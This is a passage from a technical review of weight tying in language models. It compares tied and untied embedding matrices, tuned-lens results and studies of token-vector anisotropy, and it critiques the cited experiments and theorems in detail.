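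The main problem is that the effect was small. Without scaling, the shared matrix was closer to the untied output matrix than to the untied input matrix by 0.168, and multiplying the input gradient by 5 reduced this difference by only an eighth, to 0.147. If the input role still supplied 30% of the gradient, as it did early in training, the scaling would have raised its share to about 68%. Yet the matrix still looked much more like an output matrix, so something besides the relative length of the gradients must account for most of the resemblance. AdamW may explain part of the weak response, since wherever the input gradient was already larger than the output gradient, AdamW's divisor would have grown with it and cancelled much of the increase.

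Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each setting only once, so nobody knows how much these similarities vary when only the random seed changes. The drop of 0.015 in similarity to the output matrix is the more convincing change, especially as a factor of 10 also produced a drop at step 1,000. But any disturbance that made training less effective could have reduced this similarity. The rise in similarity to the input matrix is harder to explain that way, but it was only 0.006 at step 10,000 and 0.001 at step 1,000. It is reasonable to believe that the gradient balance has some influence on the matrix, but these runs aren't enough to establish that it is the main cause.

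Training became slightly less effective. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose from 35.71 to 36.64, about 2.6%. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 27.8% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but fell from 57.6% to 54.8% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the models were nearly equal, at 75.5% and 75.7%.

The question-answering scores are weak evidence about the value of rebalancing, because after so little training the models still scored close to chance on several of these tests. OpenBookQA has four answer choices per question, so guessing would score 25%, and the gain was 11 of its 500 questions.

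In a more drastic change, Lagzian and colleagues let only one role's gradient reach the shared matrix of their small tied model and trained the rest of the network as usual. The results after 459 million tokens were as follows.

| Gradient reaching the shared matrix | Validation loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Input role only | 4.051 | 57.5 |
| Output role only | 3.763 | 43.1 |
| Both | 3.740 | 42.1 |

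Removing the output gradient raised the loss by 0.312, while removing the input gradient raised it by only 0.024. The layers can evidently work with input vectors trained only for output, with a modest increase in loss. Each setting was again run only once, but the increase is probably real, because the loss varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.003 in a closely related test of the same optimiser at a slightly earlier point. The result may not carry over exactly to AdamW, because this optimiser, unlike AdamW, gives nearly every row a step of the same length.

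Removing the input gradient gives better evidence than scaling it that most of the useful training of a shared matrix comes from its output role, although the removal experiment measured loss, not how closely the shared matrix resembles untied ones. The two experiments also give little reason to reweight the gradients, because multiplying the input gradient by 5 raised perplexity by 2.6% in one model and removing it raised perplexity by 2.4% in the other.

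An experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that the input gradient can be useful even to a matrix that serves only as the output. They gave a 142-million-parameter model two tables, A and B, and used A as the unembedding and the average of A and B as the input embedding. Since B can take any value, this model can represent everything that an ordinary untied model can, but A still receives half of the input gradient. The two-table model's loss was 0.007 below the tied baseline's, whereas ordinary untying had slightly raised the loss in their separate comparison. They trained the two-table model and its baseline only once each, with the same random seed, so such a small gain would need repeating before anyone relied on it.

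## How tied matrices compare with untied ones, and what early layers work with

If most of the training updates to a shared matrix come from its use at the output, the trained matrix should resemble the output matrix of an untied model. Checking this requires comparing matrices from separate training runs, and the coordinates in one run are unrelated to those in another.

For example, turning the earlier vectors New = (1, 0), York = (0.8, 0.6) and city = (0, 1) 90 degrees anticlockwise gives New = (0, 1), York = (−0.6, 0.8) and city = (−1, 0). The vectors keep their lengths and the angles between them, and a model whose layers had turned with them would make the same predictions. But each token's new vector is perpendicular to its old one, so comparing the two matrices directly gives a cosine similarity of 0 for every token, even though the matrices hold the same information.

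### Ways to compare two matrices

Lopardo and colleagues therefore aligned the matrices before comparing them. Let X and Y be two matrices whose rows x_i and y_i belong to the same token. Procrustes analysis finds the orthogonal matrix R (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that minimises the sum of ‖x_i R − y_i‖² over all tokens. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is AΣBᵀ, then R = ABᵀ. The average cosine similarity between x_i R and y_i measures how alike the matrices are. A looser comparison replaces R with an unrestricted d × d matrix fitted by least squares, which can also stretch some directions and shrink others.

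A fitted map finds some similarity even between unrelated matrices, and Lopardo and colleagues give no baseline for this. For two random matrices with V rows of d numbers, the expected similarity is about √(d/V) after a linear map and 0.85 times that after a rotation. OLMo-1B has about 50,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers, so the similarity expected by chance is roughly 0.20 after a linear map and 0.17 after a rotation. In the gradient-scaling experiment, the unscaled shared matrix had a similarity of 0.172 to the untied input matrix after 1,000 steps. This is no better than chance, so there was almost no resemblance yet for the scaling to change.

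Nearest neighbours can be compared without aligning the matrices first, because rotating a matrix doesn't change them. Lopardo and colleagues list each token's ten nearest neighbours in both matrices and calculate the fraction that the two lists share. This fraction would be about 0.0002 for unrelated matrices. They also build a graph from each matrix by linking tokens to their neighbours, place both graphs in a common space, and measure how much the two layouts differ. This spectral distance is lower when the neighbourhoods are more alike.

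### The shared matrix looks more like an output matrix

Lopardo and colleagues compared three pairs of models: the tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, the tied Qwen3-4B with the untied Qwen3-8B, and the tied GPT-Neo-2.7B with the untied Pythia-2.8B, both from EleutherAI. They used only the two neighbour measures for the Qwen3 pair because those models have vectors of different lengths.

| Models | Matrices | Similarity after rotation | Similarity after linear map | Shared neighbours | Spectral distance |
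|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Tied, untied output | 0.669 | 0.719 | 0.733 | 0.588 |
| OLMo-1B | Tied, untied input | 0.420 | 0.525 | 0.496 | 1.373 |
| OLMo-1B | Untied input, untied output | 0.440 | 0.574 | 0.455 | 1.349 |
| Qwen3 | Tied, untied output | – | – | 0.710 | 0.809 |
| Qwen3 | Tied, untied input | – | – | 0.366 | 1.441 |
| Qwen3 | Untied input, untied output | – | – | 0.366 | 1.421 |
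| GPT-Neo/Pythia | Tied, untied output | 0.507 | 0.637 | 0.408 | 1.035 |
| GPT-Neo/Pythia | Tied, untied input | 0.376 | 0.507 | 0.372 | 1.462 |
| GPT-Neo/Pythia | Untied input, untied output | 0.456 | 0.518 | 0.611 | 0.949 |

On every measure in the table, the tied matrix is closer to the untied output matrix than to the untied input matrix. The difference is large for OLMo-1B and Qwen3. The tied matrix is more similar to the output matrix of a separately trained model than that model's own input and output matrices are to each other. Without alignment, the values for tied against untied matrices all lie between 0.000 and 0.014, as one would expect from unrelated coordinates, though Lopardo and colleagues also count this comparison as support.

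The comparison between GPT-Neo and Pythia is harder to interpret. Pythia's input and output matrices share 61.1% of their neighbours with each other, but only 37.2% and 40.8%, respectively, with GPT-Neo's shared matrix. This is probably partly because Pythia's two matrices come from the same run and use the same tokens. GPT-Neo divides text into tokens differently, and the two vocabularies have 36,938 tokens in common. Such differences lower both GPT-Neo figures, so the useful comparison is between 40.8% and 37.2%, which favours the output matrix only slightly. The 61.1% overlap also means that Pythia's two matrices have largely similar groupings of tokens, so a shared matrix has less room to resemble one more than the other.

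None of the pairs differs only in whether the embeddings are tied. The two OLMo-1B models were trained on different versions of Dolma, the Allen Institute's text collection. The Qwen3 models differ in size, and Alibaba hasn't published their training data. Each model also comes from a single training run. Comparing two untied models that differ only in their random seed would help, because nobody knows how similar their output matrices, or their input matrices, would be.

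The missing figure for input matrices matters most because an untied input matrix keeps more of its random starting values than an output matrix does. No map can match those values to another run's, so some of the input matrix's lower similarity to the tied matrix may come from noise rather than from a different organisation of the tokens.

Cosine similarity ignores row length, so Lopardo and colleagues also plotted each row's length against how often its token occurs in English text, using OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps. In both the tied matrix and the untied output matrix, rows get longer with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then shorter for the most common tokens. The untied input matrix has no such pattern, but its row lengths had hardly changed since the start of training. The plots are good evidence that the output role sets the row lengths early in training, but a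 fully trained input matrix might have a similar pattern.

Press and Wolf had found the same resemblance in recurrent networks. Their test had fewer confounds because the tied and untied models used the same data. For each matrix, they computed the cosine distance between the two words in many pairs. They then used rank correlation to measure how similarly two matrices ordered the pairs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

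| Matrices | Small recurrent model | Large recurrent model | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, untied output | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Tied, untied input | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Untied input, untied output | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

The small model's tied matrix also matched human judgements of word similarity about as well as the untied output matrix did, and much better than the untied input matrix. With training on text8, the tied matrix and the untied output matrix both scored 0.50 on the MEN benchmark, while the untied input matrix scored 0.26. In word2vec, tying damages the vectors, and the untied input and output matrices resemble each other more than either resembles the tied matrix.

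Results from recurrent networks, OLMo-1B and Qwen3 agree well enough to accept that a shared matrix is mostly an output matrix. Its similarities to the input matrix are still well above chance, and could come from training in the input role or from structure that any two token matrices have in common.

### What each role needs the rows to encode

Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024), in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, asked when the two roles need the same thing from a token's row. They define two kinds of equivalence between tokens u and v:

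- u and v are semantically equivalent if replacing one with the other in any text leaves the model's correct predictions for the other positions unchanged.
- u and v are conditionally equivalent if they are equally likely to fill the gap in every context.

Their example is "empty" and "full". In "the ? of water is half empty", changing "empty" to "full" hardly affects the missing word, which is probably "glass" or "cup" either way. In "the glass of water is half ?", both words are about equally likely. The two words are therefore nearly equivalent both as input and as output.

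Bertolotti and Cazzola prove that conditionally equivalent tokens must have identical rows in the output matrix of an optimal model. If tokens u and v always have the same probability, their logits are always equal, so h · (u_u − u_v) = 0 for every final vector h, where u_u and u_v are the tokens' output rows. When the final vectors include d linearly independent ones, u_u − u_v must be zero. The proof works for any network that ends in a matrix multiplication and a softmax.

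Their theorem for the input matrix is much less useful. It covers a network with one simplified attention layer and bounds the distance between the input rows of two semantically equivalent tokens:

‖e_u − e_v‖ ≤ 2 × max(‖X_u‖, ‖X_v‖)

Here X_u and X_v contain the input rows of the same context with u or v in the same position, and the theorem uses the context that gives the smallest bound. Since e_u is a row of X_u, its length is at most the norm of X_u, and the same is true of e_v and X_v. The distance between two vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths, so the bound holds for any two tokens, whether or not they are equivalent. The claim that the input role brings tokens of similar meaning together therefore rests on intuition and experiments.

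The main experiment used strings of seven binary digits, followed by a symbol showing whether the number of ones was even or odd. The model had to fill in one hidden digit. The digits 0 and 1 each had two interchangeable symbols. The two symbols for 1 were equally common, so they were semantically and conditionally equivalent. One symbol for 0 was used 10% of the time and the other 90%, so they were only semantically equivalent.

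As Bertolotti and Cazzola had predicted, a small untied transformer moved the two symbols for 0 closer to each other in its input matrix, and did the same with the two symbols for 1, but in its output matrix it did this only with the symbols for 1. The tied model was slightly less accurate, and the distance between its two symbols for 0 varied a lot between runs. When Bertolotti and Cazzola removed the second symbol for 0, so that symbols equivalent as inputs were always equivalent as outputs too, the tied model did slightly better than the untied one.

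On this account, tying does no harm if the tokens that are semantically equivalent are exactly those that are conditionally equivalent. Bertolotti and Cazzola treat this condition as a strict version of the distributional hypothesis, the linguist Zellig Harris's 1954 idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. English satisfies it only roughly. "A" and "an" tend to follow the same kinds of text, so their output rows should be similar, but different words follow them, so their input rows should differ.

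The condition also concerns only which rows should coincide, so meeting it doesn't remove the symmetry of a tied direct path. However, when Bertolotti and Cazzola used two layers and vectors of 32 numbers instead of one layer and vectors of four, the tied model was as accurate as the untied one, even though the symbols for 0 still broke the condition. They suggest the extra parameters compensated for the shared matrix. Language models have far more layers, but also far more tokens to accommodate.

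### A token's two vectors in an untied model

Within one untied model, the input and output rows belong to the same residual stream, so they can be compared directly. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) compared them in several untied models and found that a token's input and output vectors are largely perpendicular. Lopardo and colleagues found similar results in their unaligned comparisons, where the average cosine similarity between a token's two rows was 0.012 in the untied OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B.

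The two matrices still hold related information. After a rotation, their similarity rises to 0.440 in OLMo-1B and 0.456 in Pythia-2.8B, so they partly repeat the same arrangement of tokens in different directions. Guha concludes that the layers gradually move each vector from an input space to a distinct output space. Perpendicular rows are expected in a space with thousands of dimensions, and training on the next-token task does little to bring a token's two rows together.

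### What the tuned lens finds in the early layers

Lopardo and colleagues argue that a matrix suited to output gives the early layers poor material to work with. Their evidence comes from the tuned lens. For the stream vector h_ℓ at layer ℓ, the lens computes the logits

W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

where the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ form a corrector for that layer. Researchers train the corrector so that the lens's probabilities q come as close as possible to the model's final probabilities p. They measure the remaining mismatch by the KL divergence, averaged over many positions:

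D = p_1 log₂(p_1 / q_1) + … + p_V log₂(p_V / q_V)

The result, in bits, is zero when the two predictions agree and very large when the lens gives almost no probability to a token the model predicts strongly. Some divergence is inevitable at the input layer, because the stream there contains no information about earlier tokens.

Lopardo and colleagues found more divergence there in the tied model of all three pairs, even though tied models' input rows already use the output matrix's coordinates. The last column gives the largest divergence possible for a uniform guess, which assigns every token the same probability.

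| Models | Tied, input layer | Untied, input layer | Limit for a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 9.2 bits | 7.0 bits | 15.6 bits |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B | about 17 bits | about 7 bits | 15.6 bits |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | about 25 bits | about 12 bits | 17.2 bits |

The difference between GPT-Neo and Pythia grows from 10 to 15 bits in the early layers, then shrinks. For this pair and for Qwen3, the tied and untied curves start to converge around layer 10. Lopardo and colleagues interpret this as a penalty on the first layers, which contribute less to the prediction, so later layers have to compensate.

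The limit in the last column is a reason to doubt that reading for two of the pairs. If every q_j is 1/V, the divergence is log₂ V minus the entropy of the model's own prediction. Entropy can't be negative, so this divergence is at most log₂ V, or 17.2 bits for Qwen3's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Setting A_ℓ and b_ℓ to zero gives a uniform guess for Qwen3, so a well-trained corrector should stay below this limit. The corrector for Qwen3-4B ended up nearly 8 bits above it. GPT-Neo's corrector was also above its limit, but GPT-Neo's normalisation adds a bias, so setting A_ℓ and b_ℓ to zero would give a fixed guess that isn't exactly uniform.

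A divergence above the limit means that the lens's predictions are confident but wrong, which suggests that the correctors had not finished training. Lopardo and colleagues trained them for the same number of steps in both models of a pair, but those in the tied model may have needed more. Correctors usually start by leaving the vector unchanged. At the input layer of a tied model, the lens therefore starts by multiplying a token's row by the same matrix the row came from, and tends to predict the current token with high confidence. In an untied model, the token's input and output rows are nearly perpendicular, so the lens starts without this error. The Qwen3 curves also suggest poor training, because the divergence of both models rises again in the final layers, where leaving the vector unchanged should already work well.

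OLMo-1B gives better evidence, because both of its values are well below the limit and the tied model is still 2.2 bits worse. A linear correction therefore probably recovers less of the final prediction from tied input rows than from untied ones. This difference could arise without any harm to the first layer. An untied input matrix can store some information about likely next tokens in a form that a linear map can read, while a tied model may compute that information in its first MLP instead.

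Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may compensate for the difference, and other evidence suggests that any lasting harm is small. In the experiment by Lagzian and colleagues, the loss was only 0.024 higher for a tied model whose shared rows received no training for the input role.

### Do untied models predict better?

A more direct test is to train tied and untied models on the same text and compare their losses. Developers seldom publish such comparisons. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) notes that much pre-training research includes few or no experiments with tying.

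Critics of tying usually cite a 2020 result from Chung and colleagues, who trained multilingual models similar to BERT, which fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The untied version had 269 million parameters during pre-training and the tied one had 177 million. The researchers dropped the extra output matrix before fine-tuning, so both versions had 177 million parameters when tested on XTREME. Untying raised the average score from 62.3 to 62.7. The largest gain was on TyDi, a question-answering test, where exact matches rose from 40.7% to 42.8%, while the scores for recognising names and paraphrases each fell by 0.3 points. The overall benefit is small and was found in a different kind of model, and the untied version had about 50% more parameters during pre-training.

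Four works from 2026 compare tied and untied matrices in models that predict the next token. One is the work by Luo and colleagues. The others are *Leviathan*, by Batley and Saha, which proposes a new kind of input embedding; *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, by Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues; and *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32g*, a blog post by Thomas about a model the size of GPT-2 Small. The losses are in nats and are comparable only within a row, because the tests used different text and vocabularies.

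| Source | Model size | Tied loss | Untied loss | Change from untying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni and colleagues | 4M, without embeddings | 6.78 | 6.68 | −0.10 |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | 28M, without embeddings | 5.00 | 4.97 | −0.03 |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | 75M, without embeddings | 4.59 | 4.62 | +0.03 |
| Thomas | 124M tied, 163M untied | 3.874 | 3.692 | −0.182 |
| Luo and colleagues | 142M tied, 181M untied | 2.874 | 2.882 | +0.009 |
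| Luo and colleagues | 330M tied | 2.643 | 2.646 | +0.003 |
| Batley and Saha | 407M tied, 611M untied | 2.784 | 2.801 | +0.017 |

The largest difference in the table is the least informative. Thomas's tied model started with a loss of about 460, whereas a uniform guess over its 50,257 tokens gives a loss of about 11. The software fills an input embedding with random numbers of standard deviation 1 but keeps those of an output layer within 0.036 of zero. Thomas's output layer shared the input embedding's starting values, which were far too large for it, so the model began with very confident wrong predictions. The result shows that a tied model's starting values need care, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from sharing and how much from the bad starting values.

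Without that run, untying helped the two smallest models and slightly hurt the larger ones. If sharing did more harm as models grew, we would expect the opposite pattern. One possible explanation is that a second embedding table adds a lot of capacity to a model whose layers have only 4 million parameters. But the differences are small and mostly come from single runs, so they don't establish a firm trend in either direction.

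Batley and Saha's untied model was 0.178 behind the tied one after 0.26 billion tokens of training, but only 0.017 behind after 8.4 billion. The gap was closing more and more slowly, but a longer run might have put the untied model ahead. Their vocabulary of 200,376 tokens also makes a second table unusually hard to train, because most tokens in such a large vocabulary are rare, so their untied input rows seldom receive a gradient.

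Another of their models supports this explanation. It keeps a separate output matrix but replaces the input table with a small trained function that computes each token's vector from parts shared between tokens, so training on other tokens also improves the vectors of rare ones. With the same layers and about 409 million parameters in total, it reached a loss of 2.724, which is 0.060 lower than the tied model's. Compared with tied models, this design reduced perplexity by 81% on tokens that each make up less than one ten-millionth of the training text, and by under 3% on those that each make up more than one ten-thousandth. Separate input and output vectors can evidently help if the input vectors are easy enough to learn, though the gain may come from the new function as much as from the separation.

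The parameters in a second table could also be used elsewhere in the model. Luo and colleagues added four layers to their 24-layer tied model at the 330-million-parameter scale, which took about as many parameters as a second table. The extra layers lowered the loss by 0.017, whereas untying brought no gain. This trade-off changes in models with many billions of parameters, where a second table is a small part of the total, but none of these comparisons used models near that size.

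## Why token vectors end up pointing the same way

In many language models, the token vectors lean towards one shared direction instead of spreading evenly around the origin, so even unrelated tokens have a clearly positive cosine similarity. Researchers call this anisotropy, and an even spread isotropy. The main explanations start from the output role, where gradient updates move the correct token's row towards the final vector h and every other row away from it.

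### Measuring the shared direction

Let w_1 to w_V be the rows of a token matrix W, and let μ be their average. The average cosine similarity covers every pair of different tokens:

A(W) = (sum of cos(w_i, w_j) over all i ≠ j) / (V² − V)

It is close to 0 for an even spread and 1 if all the vectors point the same way.

Many papers instead report a ratio that Arora and colleagues introduced in 2016 and simply call it isotropy. It compares a sum of exponentials, the partition function, in different directions c:

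Z(c) = exp(c · w_1) + … + exp(c · w_V)

I(W) = smallest Z(c) / largest Z(c)

The directions are the unit eigenvectors of WᵀW, which are perpendicular and follow the main axes of the cloud of vectors. If the vectors are spread evenly, Z is similar along every axis and I(W) is close to 1.

The relative mean length is ‖μ‖ divided by the average length of the rows. It is 0 when the vectors cancel out and 1 when they all point the same way.

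For the earlier vectors New = (1, 0), York = (0.8, 0.6) and city = (0, 1), the average cosine similarity is 0.47. Their mean is (0.6, 0.53), so the relative mean length is 0.80. Z is 6.77 at the first eigenvector, (0.8, 0.6), and 3.27 at the second, (0.6, −0.8), so I(W) is 3.27/6.77, or 0.48.

When the vocabulary is large and all rows have the same length, the average cosine similarity is almost exactly the square of the relative mean length. I(W) also depends on the lengths of the vectors, so doubling every vector changes I(W) but neither of the other measures. If the vectors are short and evenly spread except for a common shift of length m, I(W) is roughly e^(−m).

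The choice of measure matters. In 108 small models, Kulkarni and colleagues found that average cosine similarity was closely related to effective rank (roughly the number of dimensions a matrix really uses), while I(W) was largely unrelated to either. Shravan compared six recent large models and found about 60 times as much anisotropy in gpt-oss-120B as in the next most anisotropic model. The ratio may be that large mainly because the other five values were close to zero.

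### A narrow cone in a translation model

In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) trained a tied transformer to translate English into German. They used singular value decomposition to reduce its token matrix to two dimensions and plotted the result. The token vectors lay in a narrow cone on one side of the origin, and almost all pairs had a positive cosine similarity. A recurrent translation model gave similar results.

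For comparison, the paper also plots word2vec vectors and the output rows of a network that classifies handwritten digits. Both sets spread around the origin. The digit classifier is a weak comparison because it has ten common classes, while a language model has tens of thousands of tokens, most of them rare.

Gao and colleagues called the cone "representation degeneration" and argued that it harms both roles. When the vectors are close together, input vectors capture differences in meaning less well and output rows separate the candidates poorly.

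Their explanation is based on how rare most words are. Over 90% of the words in their training data each make up less than a thousandth of the text, and even "is" makes up only about 1%. Training therefore pushes almost every row away from the final vector at nearly every position, and seldom pulls a row towards it. If the final vectors share a direction, the rows of rare tokens will all end up pointing away from it.

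### When a row can escape to infinity

Gao and colleagues made this precise for a token that never occurs in the training text. Let w be its output row, let h_1 to h_M be the final vectors at all M positions, and hold everything else fixed. The row affects the loss only through the softmax denominators, so training minimises the average over all positions of

log(exp(h_i · w) + C_i)

where C_i is the sum of the exponentials of the other tokens' logits. Each term gets smaller as h_i · w falls.

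A uniformly negative direction is a vector v for which v · h_i is below zero at every position. If one exists, moving an unused token's row w along it lowers every term of the loss, which keeps approaching its lower limit, the average of log C_i, without reaching it. The best row is therefore infinitely long. Any mixture of uniformly negative directions with positive weights is also uniformly negative, so these directions form a single convex cone. The rows of unused tokens should move out into this cone together.

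Their second theorem shows when the cone exists. A uniformly negative direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the final vectors (the set of all their weighted averages) does not contain the origin.

If the hull contains the origin, some weighted average of the final vectors is zero. For any direction v, the same weighted average of the numbers v · h_i is then also zero, so they can't all be negative. Conversely, suppose the hull excludes the origin, and let q be its closest point to the origin. Every final vector then has a positive dot product with q, so −q is a uniformly negative direction.

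For example, (−1, −1) is a uniformly negative direction for the final vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2), since its dot product with each is −3. If we add a third final vector, (−1, −1), no direction has a negative dot product with all three, because the origin is now inside their convex hull: 0.2 × (2, 1) + 0.2 × (1, 2) + 0.6 × (−1, −1) = (0, 0).

### The role of layer normalisation

Layer normalisation almost guarantees that the hull excludes the origin. Once it has subtracted the average, the scaled entries n_1 to n_d sum to zero. With gains g_k and biases b_k, entry k of the final vector is x_k = g_k n_k + b_k. Dividing each entry by its gain and adding up the results gives

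x_1/g_1 + … + x_d/g_d = b_1/g_1 + … + b_d/g_d

The right-hand side, s, doesn't depend on the text, so all final vectors lie on one flat surface. This surface passes through the origin only if s is zero, and nothing in training makes that likely. The vector with entries −1/g_k is a uniformly negative direction if s is positive, and the vector with entries 1/g_k is one if s is negative.

This argument shows that such a direction exists, but not that it has much influence. When s is close to zero, a row must move far in this direction before the loss falls noticeably. The argument also depends on both subtracting the average and adding the bias, and many recent models do neither. In those models, a uniformly negative direction exists only if the layers themselves keep all the final vectors on one side of the origin.

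Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, found that recurrent language models almost always had a uniformly negative direction, one whose dot product with every final vector is negative, even without layer normalisation. The dot product of two final vectors was almost always positive. When all these dot products are positive, the opposite of any final vector is a uniformly negative direction.

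### From unused tokens to rare ones

Most tokens do occur, so Gao and colleagues extended the argument. They split the loss for a rare token's row into a part f, from sentences without the token, and a part g, from the small share ε of sentences that contain it. The total is (1 − ε) f + ε g. Suppose that f curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least α, while g stays between −B and B and never curves downwards faster than β. If ε is less than α/(α + β), the squared distance between the best row for f and the best row for the total loss is at most

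4εB / (α − ε(α + β))

This limit shrinks to zero as the token gets rarer. Two rare tokens are absent from almost the same sentences, so they have nearly the same f and should end up with nearly the same row.

However, the theorem does not follow directly from the unused-token case, because the loss there flattens out as the row moves towards infinity and so doesn't keep curving upwards at a fixed rate. Adding a penalty on long rows would restore the curvature and give the row a finite best position.

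The theorem also explains little about weight tying, even though Gao and colleagues studied tied models. A rare token's input role affects only g, which the theorem treats as a small disturbance. The rest of the argument would apply equally to the output matrix of an untied model.

### The cosine penalty and its critics

To widen the cone, Gao and colleagues added the average cosine similarity to the training loss:

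total loss = prediction loss + (γ / V²) × (sum of cos(w_i, w_j) over all i ≠ j)

They set γ to 1. The sum in the penalty equals the squared length of the sum of all the rows, each scaled to length 1, minus V. The penalty therefore acts directly on the shared direction, and the time needed to compute it grows only in proportion to V, which keeps it practical for a large vocabulary. With the penalty, the translation model's vectors spread around the origin.

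Zhang and colleagues later tested the penalty again on recurrent language models. The table shows both sets of results. Lower perplexity and higher BLEU are better. The fine-tuned models had an extra stage of training on the same text.

| Test | Source | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 perplexity | Gao and colleagues | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| WikiText-2, fine-tuned | Gao and colleagues | 65.8 | 64.1 |
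| WikiText-2, with a cache of recent words | Gao and colleagues | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| English–German BLEU, base model | Gao and colleagues | 27.30 | 28.38 |
| English–German BLEU, big model | Gao and colleagues | 28.40 | 28.94 |
| German–English BLEU, base model | Gao and colleagues | 31.00 | 31.93 |
| WikiText-2 perplexity | Zhang and colleagues | 65.39 | 65.54 |
| WikiText-2, fine-tuned | Zhang and colleagues | 64.30 | 64.13 |
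| Penn Treebank perplexity | Zhang and colleagues | 59.14 | 58.94 |
| Penn Treebank, fine-tuned | Zhang and colleagues | 57.27 | 57.18 |

Gao and colleagues improved perplexity by at most 2.0, with the cache, and raised the BLEU scores of base translation models by 1.08 and 0.93. In the repeated tests, the penalty changed perplexity by at most 0.2.

Software may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a newer version of PyTorch lowered one model's perplexity from 56.18 to 54.94 with no other change, so they ran every model in the same version. In their table, Gao and colleagues credit the language-model baseline to an earlier paper, which suggests they didn't retrain it. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the translation tests or the test with the cache.

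They also object that the penalty pushes all pairs of tokens apart, including synonyms, which ought to stay close. And they prove that it can fail to stop degeneration. The penalty pushes an unused token's vector away from the average direction of the other tokens. If that average points away from the cone of uniformly negative directions, the penalty pushes the vector further into the cone.

Another of their theorems is less convincing. It shows that an unused token's best row still lies in the cone under a certain condition, which they report many rare words meet in trained models. With γ = 1, however, the condition amounts to the model giving the word an average probability above about 4/V, four times its probability under a uniform guess. Probabilities sum to one, so fewer than a quarter of all words can exceed this level, and rare words are the least likely to do so.

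Zhang and colleagues' own remedy is a penalty that pulls tokens together when they occur in similar contexts. It lowered the fine-tuned model's perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 57.27 to 56.44. This helped at least as much on that dataset as a penalty that pushes all tokens apart, so the gains from these penalties are poor evidence that the cone limited the models' performance. In *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control*, Huang, Huang and colleagues instead made the output matrix's singular values decline slowly, and also reported better language modelling and translation.

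### A common shift instead of a cone

Biś, Podkorytov and Liu gave a simpler description of the geometry in 2021, in *Too Much in Common*. They found that most of the anisotropy comes from one displacement that all the token vectors share. Measured from their mean, the vectors spread almost evenly. Each row is the sum of the mean and a part of its own:

w_i = μ + r_i

If the individual parts r_i all have length ρ and are roughly perpendicular to μ and to each other, the cosine similarity of any two rows is about

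‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ρ²)

Token vectors can point in similar directions because they share a large mean. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared mean μ and an individual part of length ρ, where the individual parts are orthogonal to μ and to each other. The cosine similarity between any two vectors is then ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + ρ²). With ‖μ‖ = 3 and ρ = 2, this is 0.69, and subtracting μ from every vector reduces it to zero. A round cloud of vectors far from the origin therefore fits inside a narrow cone with its tip at the origin. Gao and colleagues did not subtract the mean before plotting their vectors, so their plot can't distinguish such a cloud from a true cone.

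Biś and colleagues attributed the shift to a "common enemy effect". At each position, training pushes the vectors of all tokens except the correct one in the same direction, away from the final vector. This explanation matches Gao and colleagues' intuition and leaves out how large each push is.

### Why Adam moves the mean

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, added up the pushes. The output gradient for token j is p_j h, with an extra −h for the correct token, so the sum over the vocabulary is

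(p_1 + … + p_V) h − h = 0

The single pull on the correct token's row exactly balances all the pushes on the others. Plain gradient descent (SGD) moves each row by −η times its gradient, where η is the learning rate. It therefore changes the mean by

−(η/V) × 0 = 0

Individual rows still move, but their mean stays where it started. This also holds for a batch of predictions and for SGD with momentum, because both only add up gradients that sum to zero over the vocabulary. The common enemy effect alone therefore can't shift the mean.

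Adam, the optimiser behind AdamW, breaks this balance. For each weight, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. Leaving aside small corrections, it moves the weight by

−η × m / √v

The values of m still sum to zero over the vocabulary, but the values of m/√v generally do not unless all tokens have the same v. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured v during training and found it roughly proportional to how often a token occurs. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam therefore multiplies its gradients by a factor about 100 times larger. This amplifies the many small pushes on rare tokens relative to the pulls on common ones.

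In the earlier example with three tokens, where "York" was the correct next token, the output-role update moved York's row by 0.573 × (1, 1) and each of the other two by −0.286 × (1, 1). These changes sum to zero apart from rounding, so the mean row stayed where it was. On its first step, Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its absolute value, so York's row moves by η × (1, 1) and each of the other two by −η × (1, 1). The mean then moves by −(η/3) × (1, 1). With one correct token among 50,000, the mean would move by almost −η × (1, 1).

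These movements add up over training only if the final vectors have a common component. Otherwise the mean would drift back and forth between steps. Gao and colleagues' condition that the convex hull of the final vectors excludes the origin guarantees such a component, because the average of the vectors lies in the hull and so can't be zero. Their analysis therefore helps explain the direction of the shift, and Adam explains why the token vectors move together.

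*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) reports evidence for this link. In small models trained at high learning rates, the mean vector grew long and had a clearly non-zero cosine similarity with the final vectors, especially in runs that became unstable.

### Which optimisers keep the mean fixed

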